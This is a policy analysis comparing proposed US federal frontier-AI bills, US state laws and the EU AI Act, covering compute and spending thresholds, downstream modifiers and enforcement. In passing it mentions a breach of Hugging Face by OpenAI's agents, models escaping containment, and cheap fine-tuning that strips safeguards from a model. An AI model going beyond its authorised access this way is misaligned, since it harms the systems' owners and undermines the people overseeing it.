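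LawAI, a legal research institute, took the opposite view in comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier AI. It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. In its view, a good threshold is clear, measurable and verifiable, and correlates with the risk or benefit the policy addresses. Spending meets the first three criteria well but correlates only moderately with risk or benefit, since a company can spend a billion dollars on a model that fails. It is therefore more useful for deciding which companies a regulator should watch than for identifying dangerous models.

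### Split companies and cheap dangerous models

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their proposal. One is that a company could avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. A group that plans to spend $1.8 billion could give $600 million to each of three subsidiaries, keeping each below the $1 billion threshold.

Courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before. Under veil piercing, a court can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Banking regulators use common control tests to treat related firms as one, and labour and bankruptcy law have similar tools. An attempt to split up a frontier company would also be easy to notice because there are so few of them. This reply is convincing as long as the statute adds up the spending of related companies, which takes careful drafting.

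The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if dangerous abilities become cheap, a company far below $1 billion could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk would probably appear there first. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the serious risks behind the frontier.

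They consider a few options. A second company-based law could cover smaller firms if only a manageable number were building the dangerous systems, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

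Anthropic's McCandlish described a change in which a leading developer trains strong models with less than 10^26 operations. A spending trigger would handle this better than a compute trigger, because Anthropic spends enough to remain covered however efficient its training becomes. But a small company that learned the same methods could build a comparable model without being covered, so the proposal only delays the problem of cheap dangerous models.

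### California, New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three place duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms nearly identical.

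California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The Act also protects employees who report wrongdoing at AI developers (Center Forward, 2026).

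New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state is setting up an office to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor to examine their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required this at the time, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Center suspects that the three states coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audit. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann,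 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws add up to a national standard.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which a company must tell investors about its risks but the government doesn't judge whether the shares are a good buy. Illinois likewise requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, without deciding which models are acceptable. This keeps state officials out of technical judgements they may not be equipped to make. But a developer with a weak framework can still comply with the law by publishing and following it.

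The laws also keep a weakness of compute thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it approved of the exemption for start-ups but warned that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under any of the three laws, however much it spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss hybrids of this kind and consider them a sensible intermediate step, but one that keeps some of the faults of model-based triggers.

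### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create three tiers of developer. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of each month.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
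| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | All of the above, plus a published risk framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a verifier with a government licence |

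The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The licensed assessment, which a very large developer must hire a verifier to carry out, checks whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult, and a verifier that expected enormous benefits could accept a considerable risk.

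A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for all frameworks. The minimum requirements go further than the state laws, which a developer can satisfy by following a poor plan. Verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Breaking the transparency or verification rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

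The bill deals with only some of the company-wide risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. It covers internal use well. Frameworks must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model in-house, and large developers must send the government a summary of the resulting risks, normally every three months. But its security provisions focus on model weights. A large developer must say how it protects them, and any frontier developer must report unauthorised access to them. The theft of a secret training method, without access to the weights, would not by itself be a reportable incident.

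The size tests apply only to developers that meet the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer. A covered developer's framework only has to apply to its models above the threshold. The bill counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so it covers some models that a count of pretraining alone would miss.

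The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, but these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If developers become able to train dangerous models with only 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

A more basic problem is that the definition of "affiliate", read literally, leaves out directly owned subsidiaries. It covers a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares common control with it, in each case "through an intermediary". Suppose a parent company and a subsidiary it owns directly each spend $600 million. Together they have spent $1.2 billion, but on a literal reading they would not be affiliates, so neither would reach the large tier on spending. If the parent put a holding company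 between them, they would become affiliates and their spending would be counted together.

Congress can hardly have intended this result, and a court might avoid it. Still, the corporate splitting problem recurs here, in a bill whose tiers depend on adding companies together. Ball's separate draft statute covers an entity that "directly or indirectly" controls another, and that wording would close the loophole.

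### A lab without revenue and a start-up with a borrowed model

Suppose a laboratory raises money from investors and spends $3 billion on AI development in 36 months. It has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations but has earned only $2 million. The bill counts a company as a large frontier developer only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test. The laboratory spent three times the threshold but earned too little, so the bill does not require it to have a risk framework, undergo an audit, register or report regularly on internal use.

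The laboratory remains an ordinary frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A laboratory that only uses its model internally therefore does not have to publish a transparency report. It could spend $3 billion on a powerful secret model and tell the government nothing until a critical safety incident occurred.

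Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would almost certainly cover the same laboratory. If the laboratory spent the $3 billion within three calendar years, it must have spent more than $1 billion in at least one of them, unless it spent exactly $1 billion in each. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test presumably protects young companies, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Dropping the test from the large tier would close the gap without affecting any small firm. SB 53 has the same weakness because its large tier depends on revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

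In the second example, a downstream modifier, a start-up, takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the fine-tuning costs $10,000. The bill, like SB 53, adds the fine-tuning compute to that of the original run, so the finished model's total is 2.0001 × 10^26 operations.

As with SB 53, it's unclear whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is training, and the resulting model meets the threshold, which suggests that the start-up is covered. But the bill's definition refers to training a model "using" the required amount of computing power, and the start-up used almost none of that power.

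Under the reading that covers the start-up, it must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. Each day without one could cost it up to $1 million, on a project with a computing bill of $10,000. It spends far too little to owe a framework or an audit. Under the other reading, nobody has to report on the altered version, even if the fine-tuning removed the original model's safeguards.

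SB 1047's separate minimum for fine-tuning would clearly have exempted the start-up, but also a modifier who cheaply removed a dangerous model's safeguards. A better rule for the FRONTIER Act might generally exempt small modifiers but require a short report from anyone who releases a frontier model after deliberately weakening its safeguards.

### What hosts, resellers and small modifiers owe

A company that only hosts or resells a frontier model has no duties under the bill's reporting and verification rules. The bill assigns the transparency report to "the frontier developer of such model", and a host that has trained no frontier model is not a frontier developer. This is true even though hosting counts as deploying, since "deploy" plainly includes making a model available to others.

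If a cloud company runs a closed model for its developer and finds that an intruder has copied the weights, the theft is a critical safety incident under the bill. The developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. The cloud company knows about the theft first, but the bill doesn't require it to tell the developer or the government. Anyone may report an incident voluntarily, and a contract would probably oblige the cloud company to warn the developer, but a reseller further down the chain may have no such contract.

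A developer must publish a new report before or when it makes a "substantial modification," meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are adding a feature, allowing customers to fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights. Requiring a new report when a developer releases the weights of a previously closed model is sensible, since the developer can't take them back, but the bill gives no new duty to those who download them.

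The FRONTIER Act would apply to those who host or modify a developer's model only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its deployment or internal use, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals on new findings. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them, a phrase that resembles the federal rule on court injunctions. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

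Unless it provides otherwise, an order also extends to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. The order's coverage of models is thus much broader than its coverage of people. Suppose the Secretary suspends an open-weight model that 40 companies have already downloaded. A host with a contract to serve the model for its developer would probably be acting in concert with the developer once it received the order. A company that downloaded the weights a year earlier and has never dealt with the developer probably would not. The order would apply to that company's fine-tuned copy but might not bind the company.

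The Secretary could try to serve a separate order on that company, but emergency orders are available only against frontier developers. Whether this would work therefore depends on the same unsettled question as in the start-up example. A host that had changed nothing would be even harder to reach with an order.

The bill would also limit states' ability to fill this gap by barring them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. A company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore owe no federal duties, and a state could not require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. States could still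 protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate companies that only deploy models.

Howell (2026) makes a more general criticism in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers, which cannot manage it alone. The FRONTIER Act leaves most risk management in those industries to other laws. This division is reasonable for harms that depend on the setting, but the host that discovers stolen weights is dealing with the kind of risk the bill is about.

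### The ARI blueprint and Anthropic's draft

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover the laboratory with $3 billion in spending as long as the laboratory was still training on that scale. It would not cover the start-up with the $10,000 fine-tune.

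ARI proposes government examiners, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on private ones. A standing team would inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, while other officials would test the models. Private verifiers could help later, once the government was satisfied that enough capable ones existed. ARI thinks no healthy market for such verifiers exists yet, and its plan doesn't need one. The plan depends on the government hiring enough experts, which is hard when AI companies compete for the same people.

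Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided that payment did not depend on the result.

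| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who checks developers | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private verifiers | Registered evaluators, without a licence |
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials for 72 hours, longer if they petition a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
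| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Leaves stricter state rules in place | Overrides them |

Safety advocates attacked the draft at once. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This seems likely, since a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator has little reason to hire a strict one. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also work for the companies they assess, but they could lose their licences for failing to catch problems.

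The other main difference is the power to stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a court, which would decide every question afresh and consider the harm a blocking order would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order without going to court first. Except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge that order in court until a final one replaced it. This would give one official a great deal of power for up to 45 days, but a court case might take too long if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid.

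Hashim says Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would cover too many companies. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and that compliance costs could give rich laboratories an advantage over smaller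 rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right about the trend. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the cost will fall as computing gets cheaper. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's models makes Sacks's figure for the frontier less convincing. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks could miss some of the strongest models on the market.

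A company-size test could address both concerns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August that many of the rules the company has supported exempt firms below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026). A threshold of 10^25 combined with a spending minimum of $100 million or more would cover efficient models from rich laboratories and exempt most start-ups. It would not cover a dangerous model from a small company, the case for which Ball and Ramakrishnan had no good answer.

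### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. They introduced the narrower bill on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

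The bill was still before Congress when Anthropic's draft leaked in October, and Amodei was still calling for federal legislation at the end of November. If the bill has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

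## The EU AI Act: duties on model providers and on those who modify models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both models and deployments. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. One company can owe duties for a model it trained, a product it built on that model and its own use of the product.

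The Act applies to companies that modify someone else's model, but its legislators did not specify when such a company takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supplied a test in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

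### Three layers of duty holder

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes three main roles in the AI supply chain under the Act. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A system provider supplies an AI product, which often contains someone else's model. A deployer uses the product under its own authority. For example, a developer that sells API access to a language model is a model provider, a software company that uses the model to build a tool for ranking college applicants is a system provider, and a college that buys the tool is a deployer.

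A system provider's duties depend mainly on what the product is for. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are products or safety components that certain EU product laws already cover, and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice and access to education. The tool for ranking applicants would be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage the tool's risks continuously and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure.

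Lighter duties apply to other systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must now inform users that they are dealing with an AI. Deployers have disclosure duties too. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements must put up a notice (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The duties on model providers usually do not apply to companies that host or resell models. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, so a later reseller does not place it on the market again. When a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider.

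A developer can also place a model on the market without selling it, by using it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. This covers some of the in-house use for which the FRONTIER Act does not require transparency reports.

### The thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small developer could struggle to apply this definition, so the Commission added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

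The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. In one of its examples, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

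The test can misclassify a model, and the Act's definition then prevails. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could do widespread damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

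| Class of model | How a model qualifies | What its provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Significant generality; the indicative line is 10^23 operations | Keep technical documentation for regulators; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere (Articles 53 and 54) |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; or designation by the Commission | All of the above, and notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack (Articles 52 and 55) |

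A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts and allows it to be off by up to 30%. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore have estimated 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith and sent no notice.

The guidelines also settle some of the counting questions that American drafters left open. A developer must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that it does not publish, including data it discards. In the earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter model learned partly from ten trillion synthetic tokens. If the developer had kept only one token in ten, it would have generated 100 trillion, using 8 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the 3.6 × 10^25 used in the training run. But a developer that distils a larger "parent" model into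 a smaller one need not count the compute used to train the parent, so a small model can gain a lot of ability from its parent and still have a low official total.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise over time, and will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model with 2 × 10^25 operations may have a good case once the most advanced models use 10^27. This partly answers the complaint David Sacks made about a 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, though a company still has to prepare its case and must meet all the duties while the Commission considers it. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it regards them as the provider's way of managing risks that the model still poses.

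The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also adjust the compute threshold and add benchmarks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let American officials only raise the threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower.

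A voluntary Code of Practice contains most of the detail about systemic risk and gives providers a straightforward way to show that they comply. Providers that follow the Code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a provider to decide who inside the company owns each risk, who oversees and monitors it, and who gives assurance that the arrangements work. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to start from the company partly to regulate internal processes like these. The EU covers some of them even though its rules apply to companies because of the models they provide.

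### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The guidelines apply this in four steps:

1. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
2. As an indication of this, the modifier must have used more than a third of the original model's training compute.
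3. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original total and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure replaces it. The line becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, or about 3.3 × 10^22.
4. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added.

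For the model with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the line is 1.2 × 10^25. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens, a large set of examples by most companies' standards. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 operations

The company would have to do 500 times as much training to reach the threshold. The modified model has the same number of parameters as the original, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. A modifier crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which in this case means more than five trillion.

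The fallback figures can produce a much lower threshold, which is even clearer with a smaller model that has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens.

| Original model | What the modifier knows | Line in operations | Further training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 operations | The total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 trillion tokens |
| The same | Only that it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
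| 70 billion parameters, 5.9 × 10^24 operations | The total | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.7 trillion tokens |
| The same | Only that it has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion tokens |

Fine-tuning the smaller model on 100 billion tokens thus puts a company far below the threshold if the developer has disclosed the model's total training compute, but above it if the developer has kept the figure secret and the company cannot work it out. The Act does little to help the company find out. In an FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission lists computing resources in the documentation for regulators, but not among the things a developer must tell downstream companies. Adding the compute figure to the downstream documents would remove most of the problem.

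The limit on a modifier's duties does not apply to the most demanding ones. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the threshold becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, which the guidelines do not confine to its own modification. One reason for this is that the altered model's risks come from the old and new training together. But the modifier would have to assess a model whose original training it may know little about.

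### Small changes with large effects

The European Commission gives several reasons for setting the threshold so high. EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes, and a modification on this scale probably involves enough data to matter for copyright. The Commission also thinks it is fair to hold the modifier responsible, because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so much further training would change the systemic risk. It set the threshold relative to the original training compute so that companies modifying small models would not face a stricter test than those modifying large ones. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold in 2025 and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". According to the FAQ, most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

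These are good reasons to exempt most fine-tuning. A company that teaches a model its house style shouldn't have to write a copyright policy for a general-purpose model. But the same reasons give weaker support for measuring every modification by its compute. One company might use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train the 400-billion-parameter model on Finnish and Estonian text, mostly improving its command of those languages. Another might use 2.4 × 10^22 to train it to answer the dangerous requests that the developer had taught it to refuse. The first company would become a provider with a full set of systemic-risk duties. The second would be at one five-hundredth of the compute threshold, although it had done far more to make the model dangerous.

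The guidelines might still cover the second company, because the underlying test is whether the systemic risk has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment. But in its FAQ it tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that sentence could fairly complain if the Commission later took action against it for a small fine-tune.

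The original developer remains the provider of its own model and must continue to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Whether it can act on a dangerous modification depends on who holds the weights. If the modifier fine-tunes the model through the developer's API, the developer can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or withdraw the altered version. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may also determine which of the two counts as having modified the model. Once a modifier has downloaded the weights, the developer may never learn of the change and cannot reverse it. This leaves an accountability gap for any resulting failure, unless the Commission treats the small modifier as a provider.

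Two further cases show how a rule about shares of compute can miss large changes. Suppose three companies modify the 400-billion-parameter model one after another, and each adds 10^25 operations. Each has used less than a third of the original compute, but together they have added 83% of the original amount. In the second case, a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just too few for the presumption of systemic risk. A modifier then adds 2 × 10^24, less than a third of the original compute. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so the altered model meets the presumption. But neither company is clearly its provider, because the developer did not make this version and the modifier used too little compute to take over as provider. The guidelines do not work through either case. The Commission could reasonably decide that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic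 risk, and saying so in advance would help.

### Developers that stay out of the EU

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. If a non-EU developer sells its model to a non-EU application builder, and the builder then launches its product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market with the product, and the developer as the model's provider.

But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products that contain its model, the builder becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own system. The Commission wants every general-purpose model in use in the EU to comply with the Act, so someone must be responsible for each one.

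A builder in this position would be responsible for training it had no part in. It would have to document how the developer trained and tested the model, summarise training data it may never have seen and, if the model had systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. For these builders, the guidelines bring back the problem Cobbe and colleagues saw in the draft Act. In practice few builders could comply without the developer's help, so a developer's exclusion of the EU may work much like a ban on using its model there. That outcome is defensible, because a developer that wants no European duties should not get European customers through a third party, but it is hard on a builder who discovers the exclusion only after launching.

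### What must pass down the chain

Article 53 requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission, this must cover:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the provider's policy on acceptable use;
- its architecture, its parameters, and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to build it into a product;
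- the type and origin of its training and testing data, and how the provider selected them.

The provider must offer these documents without being asked and keep them up to date. This duty partly addresses the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, but it does not help with failures that appear only after the builder adds its own tools and data.

Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the college used a general office assistant to rank applicants instead of buying a special tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties meant for a software company.

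In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, set out how the original provider must help in this last situation. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This is an improvement, because the new provider needs that information. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can easily put such a statement in its standard terms, and many probably will. The college would then have a provider's duties without a right to the supplier's help.

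Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider had excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Article 25 sets a lower standard, but the Commission could apply similar scepticism to disclaimers there. A supplier that advertises its assistant to admissions offices could then not use a disclaimer to escape the duty to help them.

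### Exemptions for open-source models

A provider that releases its model as free and open-source software does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or downstream companies, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, since outsiders can learn little about the training data from published weights. These exemptions do not apply to a model with systemic risk.

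Many open-weight models would not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies to get a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. Narrow restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect arrangements as charging, such as offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. A provider may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model itself remains free.

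The argument for the exemption is that openness already provides transparency and helps research. This is a good argument when the user is a skilled engineer who can download the model and test it. But a small application builder would learn more from a document listing the model's known limitations than from the weights, and the exemption removes the duty to write one. The exemption also means that a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. If a small developer's model turns out to breach copyright, the developer is legally responsible, but the Commission has nobody in the EU to contact and may find a fine difficult to collect.

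### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply for those models. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

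The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report problems. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies.

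The requests followed the summer's security incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. A recall would work for a model behind an API, but not for copies of open weights that companies had already downloaded.

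By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Hugging Face breach also raises a question about the Act's scope, because it involved an unreleased model under evaluation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. Yet the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and it expects providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout that lifecycle. It also counts cyberattacks related to the model among the serious incidents that providers must report. These positions are hard to reconcile with the Act's definition when a model never reaches the market.

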